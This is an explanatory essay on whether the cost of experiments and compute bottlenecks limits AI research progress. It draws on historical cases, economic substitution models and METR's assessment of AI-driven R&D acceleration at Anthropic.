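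In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought the computers of the time were good enough for AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

### Shared tests for speech recognition

From 1975 to 1986 the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation. Mark Liberman, a language researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, traces this to the criticisms of John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs. Pierce had complained in 1969 that researchers built elaborate speech systems and learned nothing definite from them.

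Charles Wayne restarted the funding in the mid-1980s. He was a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and he made evaluation a condition. Every group worked with the same recordings, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the results with

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

If a speaker says 200 words, and a speech recognition program gets 12 wrong, misses 5 and adds 3, its word error rate is 10%. DARPA held a test in March 1987 and four more by October 1989, about one every eight months. By Liberman's account, researchers resented these tests at first but later tested their own systems every hour. Some groups took part without any funding.

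A common test made it far less work to agree on which speech recogniser was better, although running one cost as much as before. If ten groups each have a system and must rebuild their nine rivals' systems to compare them with their own, they have to make 90 reconstructions, and people can dispute each of them. With a common test, each group runs its own system once.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that arrangements like this are the main reason AI has advanced so fast. He says that when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a task with a fixed score and a public leaderboard, they can reproduce each other's new results within minutes and start trying to improve them. Donoho thinks these habits matter more than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and says other methods could have improved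 similarly with the same investment.

He bases this argument mostly on examples and nearly fifty years' experience of the field, rather than on measurements. DARPA's own contests fit the argument only partly. Some let contestants keep their methods secret, so the others could see who had won but couldn't build on the winner's code, yet word error rates still fell markedly. Shared data and scoring may be enough for a lot of progress, or something else may have been helping.

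Several other things could have helped. Wayne's programme brought money as well as tests, and in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) think that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Computers were also getting faster, and researchers were collecting more speech. Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had about 115 MIPS of computing power and was trained on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. DARPA's managers also set harder tasks whenever results got good, so error rates from different years aren't directly comparable and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

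Donoho also describes a contest which suggests that a cheap way to agree on which method is better may do less to speed up research. Since 1994, researchers in the CASP competition have predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins about every two years. He says the contest has followed all three of his principles rigorously. For decades the predictions improved gradually. They jumped only when researchers brought in ideas from machine learning, and DeepMind won with what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources". The shared test let everybody see at once that the new method was better, but researchers had used the test for years without finding that method.

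### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Yann LeCun writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks. In 1989, he and his colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits. Training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on his laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three-day run. The laptop could complete about 120 runs in three hours, which would have taken one workstation a year.

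Karpathy then added later ideas one after another and kept each of them as he went on.

| Version | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| With a loss function meant for sorting into categories | 4.38% |
| With the AdamW optimizer as well | 3.59% |
| With training images shifted by up to a pixel, and 60 passes through the data instead of 23 | 2.19% |
| With dropout, a simpler activation function and 80 passes | 1.59% |
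| With about seven times as many training images | 1.25% |

(Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. An activation function is the calculation that turns a unit's input into its output.)

The later ideas removed about 60% of the errors without making the network bigger. More data also helped by itself. When Karpathy trained the rebuilt 1989 network on the larger set of images and changed nothing else except the length of training, its error rate fell to 2.74%.

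LeCun's team could have tested every one of these changes in 1989 if somebody had suggested them, which suggests that they lacked ideas rather than computing power. The version with dropout took almost four times as long to train as the original, so it would have taken nearly 12 days on their workstation.

But Karpathy knew which ideas to try. A researcher in 1989 would have had a long list of candidates, most of them useless, and testing 100 of them at 12 days each would have occupied a workstation for more than three years. Even with hindsight, Karpathy tried a few changes that gave no substantial improvement, including a small version of the transformer. Researchers worked out which ideas were good over three decades, on ever faster machines. His rerun shows how much those ideas help on this task, but not how many trials it took to find them.

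The individual steps are less certain than the overall gain. The test has only 2,007 digits, so the step from 4.09% to 4.38% is a difference of about six digits and may be chance. If the difference is real, a team that kept only the changes that helped immediately would have dropped the new loss function. Because Karpathy added the changes in one order and didn't remove any from the final version, nobody can say how much each one contributes to it.

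The network trained more slowly on an A100, a powerful AI chip, than on the laptop, probably because the network is tiny and processes one image at a time. Karpathy thought a further hundredfold speed-up was possible, but only if he changed the training method so that the chip could process all the images together.

He eventually ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network. Several important later inventions matter only in much larger networks, so researchers could not have discovered their value through cheap runs at the 1989 size, however many they did. As in Moravec's history, the size of the largest trial researchers could run seems to have mattered at least as much as the cost of a small one.

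### Searching for network designs

Neural architecture search automates the trial and error of designing neural networks. In Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a network called the controller designs other networks. The computer trains each design and measures its accuracy, and the controller learns to propose more designs like the successful ones. The search produced an image-recognition network that was better than most human designs, and a new language-model component that outperformed existing components.

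Zoph and Le's search took a huge amount of computing for such small networks. One survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), says that they used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks. These figures put the total between about 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours.

Much of such a search's success may come from the number of trials. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compares a controller of this kind with random choice, giving both the same amount of computing. The controller's best design was a little over 1% better. That is a real advantage in a field where researchers compete over small margins, but random search was still workable.

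Training every candidate design from scratch took so much computation that other researchers soon looked for ways to reduce it. One method, Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), lets all the candidates share parameters, so researchers don't have to train each one separately.

In 2019 Ying and colleagues went further and did the training in advance. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), they trained each design in a fixed set of 423,624 for four different lengths of time, with three repeats, which makes just over 5 million trained networks. They published the results as a table, NAS-Bench-101. Hugging Face reports that building it took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. That is roughly two or three times the chip-hours of Zoph and Le's single search.

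Researchers testing a new search method could now look up a design's accuracy instead of training it. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives the training time as about 0.7 GPU-hours per design. Hugging Face estimates that without the table, each run of a search method would have taken between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours. If each run takes 100 GPU-hours and a TPU-hour counts as one GPU-hour, about 8,800 runs would save as much compute as building the table used. A paper that compares five methods and runs each 100 times accounts for 500 runs, so 18 such papers would be enough.

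The NAS-Bench-101 table also opened the field to researchers who couldn't afford expensive chips, as *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out. *AutoML* (2019), a survey, calls the table pioneering because it made comparisons fairer. Researchers had previously trained their networks with different settings, so readers couldn't tell whether a better result came from the search method or from the training.

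In exchange, researchers could ask fewer questions. *Neural Architecture Performance Prediction Using Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains that every design in the table repeats a small block with at most seven nodes and nine connections, and that the block can use only three operations. All the results come from CIFAR-10, a single collection of small images. *DAS* (2022) adds that these designs differ significantly from the ones researchers usually search through, because the set had to be small enough to train completely. The best network in the table is much less accurate than networks found in other searches.

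According to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), one-shot search methods couldn't use the table at first. These methods train one large network that contains all the candidates, which is why several of them need so little computing. Other researchers later worked out a way to match one-shot designs to the table's entries. Later tables cover more tasks, but some contain far fewer designs. NAS-Bench-201 has 15,625 designs and results for three sets of images, and a table for speech recognition has 8,242 designs.

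NAS-Bench-101 made search methods quicker to study, but it could lead to better networks only if methods that did well on its table of results also did well on a larger and more useful set of designs.

### What else changed in each case

| Case | What became cheaper | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs after 1990 | Running a large program | Training data, learning methods |
| Speech recognition from 1986 | Agreeing on a result | Funding, computers, recordings |
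| LeCun's digit network | One training run, about 3,000-fold | Three decades of ideas, more data |
| NAS-Bench-101 | Judging any design in the table | The designs and data that researchers studied |

In each case, researchers became able to run more or larger trials, and they mostly used them to improve whatever the trials measured. That fits the claim that the cost of trials sets the pace of research, but also several other explanations. For example, success may have attracted the resources, since researchers in chess and speech recognition could show sponsors rising scores and those in most other areas of AI couldn't. The examples are also mostly famous successes. A fair count would include fields where trials became cheap but no progress followed, and there may be many of those.

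NAS-Bench-101 comes closest to an experiment, because the compute needed for one kind of trial fell almost at once while the researchers and their ideas stayed the same. Researchers could compare how quickly search methods improved before and after 2019 on designs inside and outside its table. If the compute needed for trials was the main limit, methods should have improved faster on the designs inside the table, and the improvements that last should also work on designs outside it.

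Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if most of its researchers lost their jobs and the rest got supercomputers. Moravec worked through an example with invented numbers, in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. If human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS and the price of computing halves every year, their workstations are powerful enough in year 20. If only ten researchers remain, each with a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, their machines are powerful enough in year 14. Moravec and Hanson got as far as discussing what a proper model would need.

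Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thought that many discoveries depend on luck and that a small group gets fewer chances to be lucky. Hanson replied that the model still left out how many trials the work would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He wanted a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of people and computers. He added that if each extra researcher were always as useful as the last, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

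## Whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power

Economists have a standard formula of the kind Hanson asked for, and the recent dispute about AI research mostly turns on one number in it, r:

research output = (a × compute^r + (1 − a) × labour^r)^(1/r)

Research output is how much useful research gets done in a given time. Compute is the computing power available for experiments, and labour is research work done by people or AI systems. All three are multiples of today's amounts, so each starts at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and r sets how well one can replace the other.

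Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r), instead of r. If the elasticity is above 1, r is positive and the two inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, r is negative and they are complements, so extra labour helps only up to a point. The difference matters because a developer that can run AI systems as researchers may be able to multiply its labour by a thousand long before it can buy a thousand times as many chips.

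### The ceiling on extra labour

When r is negative, labour^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour and compute fixed at 1, the formula reduces to a^(1/r), and output can't rise above that. With a = 0.5:

| Labour | r = 0 | r = −0.2 | r = −0.5 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
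| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

(At r = 0 the formula turns into compute^a × labour^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. The elasticity is then exactly 1.)

To illustrate the last column, suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for people's work and five for waiting on chips. Unlimited labour would remove the five weeks of people's work, so the project could finish at most twice as fast. When r is closer to zero, people can also use their extra time to reduce the computation needed, for example by designing smaller tests.

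Small changes in r matter so much because their effect compounds over repeated increases in labour. Each tenfold increase raises output by a smaller percentage than the one before, and r determines how quickly these gains shrink. At r = −1, the first tenfold increase raises output by 82% and the second by only 9%. At r = −0.2, the first raises it by 177% and the second by 116%. Halving r squares the ceiling on output, so moving from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024 times the starting level.

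The ceiling also depends on a. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if a company divides its research budget to get the most for its money, a equals compute's share of that budget. About $5 billion of OpenAI's $7.81 billion in research and development spending in 2024 went to computing, so a would be roughly 0.64, which lowers the ceiling at r = −0.2 from 32 to about 9.

The most a company can speed up by adding labour also depends on its starting mix of staff and chips. With r = −0.5 and a = 0.5, a company with today's mix could speed up at most fourfold. If it had the same staff but ten times as many chips, it could speed up at most about 17-fold, because it would have fewer people relative to its chips.

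A company at the ceiling wouldn't keep improving its algorithms at a steady rate, either. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with

improvement in algorithms = constant × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of today's algorithms and F is research output from the first formula. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. When labour and compute are complements and compute is fixed, F stops growing. Progress then keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When the inputs are substitutes, φ + λ only has to be above 1, and they think that is possible.

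### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for frontier AI companies. They gathered figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) They then fitted

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

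Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is high. The estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to r = 0.61 and means that adding labour can keep raising research output without limit, even if compute is fixed. With a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would raise output about 330-fold.

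The second version of the model assumes that companies need experiments close to frontier size, which get more expensive as frontier models grow. It therefore replaces research compute with research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

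The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that wages stay the same, the price of a computation falls to a tenth of what it was, frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, and a company increases its research compute per employee a hundredfold.

| What the company buys | Change in price | Change in amount per employee | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations | a tenth of the old price | 100 times as many | 2 |
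| Full-size experiments | 10 times the old price | none | 0 |

As computations became cheaper, the company bought many more of them. Measured in experiments, the same purchases stayed constant per employee even though each experiment came to cost ten times as much, which suggests that the company couldn't do without them.

Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right. Whitfill and Wu see this as a sign that the first version is wrong, but their data make it much weaker evidence than it seems. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second equation, so adding it was likely to change the result whichever version is right. The assumption also fixes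 the number of full-size experiments for the whole decade, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond when experiments become scarcer. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing that year as on its final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect either estimate, because the constant absorbs it. But if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates are off.

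Much of the rest is guesswork too. The staff counts include people who don't do research. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When a company released no major model in a year, its training compute figure is copied from the year before.

The first estimate is sensitive to the method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would mean that output has a ceiling, though 0.89 would put it at over 300 times today's level. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check. This is only limited reassurance, because although Whitfill and Wu say they also tried calculating research compute differently, their published tables don't describe any check in which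 its ratio to training compute changes over time.

### Can labour stretch a fixed supply of chips?

With so little evidence from AI companies, people on both sides have used estimates from other industries. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI researchers used an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about five times today's pace. They concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end early. Estimates of r from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

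Tom Davidson, who wrote the reply for Forethought, thinks r for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One of his reasons is that the borrowed estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. By the formula, doubling labour raises output by 33% if r is −1 and by 41% if r is 0. Researchers studying twofold changes therefore have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 41% gain in messy data to tell whether the ceiling is 2 or doesn't exist.

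Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods give values of r closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever inputs they have. This takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The borrowed estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

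These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show that the true value is higher. AI developers have to find out whether a design still works at a hundred times the size, which manufacturers usually don't, and this could make AI research more dependent on its equipment than manufacturing is. Davidson's case for a higher value therefore rests on the specific ways labour could save compute.

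**Choosing better experiments.** Researchers with unlimited time to think could drop weak ideas before testing them, but the saving is limited as long as good ideas still need a test. If one tested change in ten helps, a team with perfect foresight could skip the other nine and find ten times as many improvements with the same chips. To save more, the team would have to put changes into a full-size run without testing them. Stopping weak runs early would also save compute, but it is risky, since the leading optimizer in Wen and colleagues' study changed during a single run.

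Researchers could run ten times as many experiments with the same computing power if they learned to trust tests at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth. People who expect computing power to be a bottleneck object that the decisive tests have to be close to full size. The evidence on small models supports them for some questions, such as how large a gain will be at much greater scale. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress, which does count against a strict version of the objection. But research staff and total computing power grew quickly in those years, which may have hidden a slowdown. According to Gundlach and colleagues, much of the measured progress also came from changes that helped because training runs kept growing.

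When better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The elasticity estimates hold compute fixed, but on this view the number of experiments can still grow. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that the frontier also improves. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten full-size experiments and its algorithms become twice as efficient. If it uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same number of chips, it can still run only ten full-size experiments. If it keeps the model's ability the same and halves the size of each run, it can run 20. But while it uses the saving for experiments, it has to put off building a more capable model.

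Some algorithmic gains may also need more compute before they do anything. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. But researchers on a fixed budget might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

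Davidson gives the most weight to two broader arguments. The first is that the borrowed estimates imply ceilings that are too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, though he bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers and accepts that a sceptic could disagree. The second is that the formula assumes the tightest bottleneck limits all progress, when AI developers have several routes to better systems and need only one to work. They could improve scaffolds, for example, or have models generate better training data. But even if changing a scaffold avoids a training run, evaluating the change still takes compute, and tests of agents on long tasks are among the fastest-growing costs in AI research.

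Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well stop it later. He puts the chance at 10% to 40% that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Effective training compute counts a gain in efficiency as if it were extra chips. He says the choice between r = −0.2 and r = 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by much more than a thousandfold. In the table above, though, when labour has grown a thousandfold, output is already three times as high with r = 0 as with r = −0.2.

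### Training takes months however many researchers there are

The formula does not include time. It implies that doubling both labour and compute doubles research output, and that unlimited amounts of both make output infinite. In practice, a training run still takes time, and researchers often need its result before they can plan the next one.

Ten of Hugging Face's small tests, run one after another, take 15 days of training. If each test also needs three days of people's time, the series takes 45 days. Hiring more researchers, or even infinitely fast ones, couldn't cut that below 15 days. If a full-size run takes 100 days, a company can complete only three a year one after another.

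Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an acceleration in AI progress once AI systems do all AI research. The estimate depends on training runs getting shorter. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time, instead of training a better one.

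Forethought's central guess, ignoring training time, is that efficiency must double about five times for the pace of progress to double. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling in efficiency. Progress therefore takes about 20% longer to accelerate. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with each doubling in efficiency, the extra doubling would make the acceleration take twice as long.

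A simple simulation gave much longer delays. It starts when AI systems have just taken over AI research and algorithmic efficiency is doubling about once a month. It ends when simulated AI ability becomes infinite, which stands for whatever limit progress would really reach.

| Doublings in efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if the first run takes 100 days |
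|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two calculations differ mainly in when training runs start to get shorter. In the first, developers have already shortened them by the time AI takes over the research. In the second, a simulation, runs are still long at the start, when software is already improving ten times as fast as today. Research would therefore lose more time to training if AI took it over suddenly than if it did so gradually.

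Both calculations may overestimate how much training runs can be shortened. Each training update starts from the result of the last, so extra chips speed up a run only up to a point. Forethought says retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide the work well enough. However, its figures leave out improvements that need no new run, such as better tools and cheaper inference.

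Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that time constrains research more generally. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the total effort available and the amount that current tools and organisation can use at once.

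AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so a million of them may duplicate much of each other's research. If the ability to divide up research improves as fast as the supply of researchers, Trammell finds that the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If this ability only keeps up with ordinary technological progress, automating research may raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely.

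He thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion in technology. But he objects to forecasting its date from past growth, because there were never enough human researchers to reach the limit he describes.

### Why past progress doesn't settle it

Cunningham and colleagues tried to get around the argument about r by measuring the whole feedback loop at once. Better AI makes research more productive, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration without extra chips or people if

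return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, and research effort, which combines staff and computing power, also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks, and estimate the third term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

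Nobody has properly measured the middle term, which is how much each additional point raises productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

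Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain in people's work is very likely an overestimate. Such a gain also raises research output less than fourfold if the chips stay the same. With a = 0.5 and r between −0.5 and 0, quadrupling labour multiplies output by only 1.8 to 2, or about 4% for each point on the index.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. The paper's finding that the loop is currently too weak therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

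We can also learn very little about r from past growth. By their figures, companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown two- to threefold a year, or a little more. When labour and compute grow at the same rate, the first formula gives the same output whatever r is. A ceiling would show up only after labour had grown much faster than compute for some time. Developers expect AI systems working as researchers to bring about that faster growth.

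AI systems that do research also run on chips, so adding more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the company buys more. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the company chose that split well, its managers valued the extra AI labour more than the experiments those chips could have run. That would suggest labour was still in short supply.

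### Measuring the trade-off directly

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this test, and Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials. Random assignment would deal with a problem in all the company data, which is that successful companies hire more people and buy more chips at the same time.

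The amounts would have to differ a lot. Suppose the test has to distinguish r = −1 from r = 0, with a = 0.5, and that teams with identical resources typically differ by about 30% in how much they achieve. The test then needs roughly 400 teams in each group if half of the teams get twice the labour, but about five in each group if they get ten times the labour.

It is hard to give a team ten times as many human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. Trammell similarly proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. He suggests using the NanoGPT contest, in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

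METR has run an early version of this experiment, varying spending instead of the number of agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found cheap improvements to NanoGPT at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's curve comes from a single run, and its costs combine running the agent with the chips for its experiments, so the result doesn't show whether progress slowed for lack of compute or lack of ideas.

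The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a substitute for an experiment. The answers would at least show which input managers feel short of now. They would show little about any ceiling on the progress that more researchers can bring without more compute, because under the formula, the answers for twice the researchers differ by only a few percentage points whether the ceiling is low or absent.

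Tests on small models also don't address the main disagreement, which is whether researchers can do without experiments near full size. A frontier developer could test this by letting some teams use full-size runs and limiting others to small ones. Ten full-size runs at GPT-4.5's estimated cost of $500 million each would total $5 billion, as much as OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024.

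## What has happened as AI does more of the research

If the cost of testing tightly limits AI research, cheap AI labour should hardly speed it up. An AI assistant can write an experiment's code in minutes, but the experiment still needs the same chips for the same number of days. AI developers have now given their researchers such assistants, and one company has let outsiders measure what happened to its pace of research.

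### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff had access to the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

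METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

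The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval implies, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

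Much depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With only the released models, a sceptic could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

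METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If the causes add up, AI raised the pace by about 0.7 times the old rate, and everything else raised it by about 0.2. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did grow, but steady growth would explain steady progress rather than a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

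METR notes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. The result is therefore evidence against the strict form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour adds almost nothing until a company can run more large experiments. That evidence would be weaker if the number of experiments Anthropic can run also started growing faster, and the public version of the assessment doesn't show whether this happened.

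### What Anthropic removed

METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Of these, experiment compute is the closest to the cost of testing. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Even if that view is right, expensive tests could slow progress a great deal without preventing it.

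Outsiders can't check any of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. METR says that much of the evidence, even unredacted, had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together.

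Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This suggests that at least some of the causes are methods rivals could copy, not just a larger supply of chips. He didn't say whether those methods make tests cheaper, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

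Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

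### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. Yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

Costly tests could account for the whole difference. Suppose a share w of a project's time used to go on waiting for training runs and tests, and the rest on hands-on work that AI now makes 12 times faster. Then

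overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ 12)

and the project goes twice as fast if w is about 45%. If this is the right explanation, Anthropic has little left to gain from better assistants, because removing the hands-on work altogether would raise the speed-up only to 2.2. (This is a simple case of the economists' ceiling on extra labour.) The sum is very sensitive to the 12, though.

| True gain in hands-on work | Share of time spent waiting that gives an overall doubling | Most that better assistants could achieve |
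|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 4 times | 33% | 3 times |
| 2 times | none | no limit |

The figure of 12 is probably too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the company. In a review from May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other problems. People have also misjudged the direction of the effect. In METR's randomised trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without (described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). They thought the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools were much weaker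 than today's, so the trial is evidence about the reliability of self-reports, not about the effect of current models.

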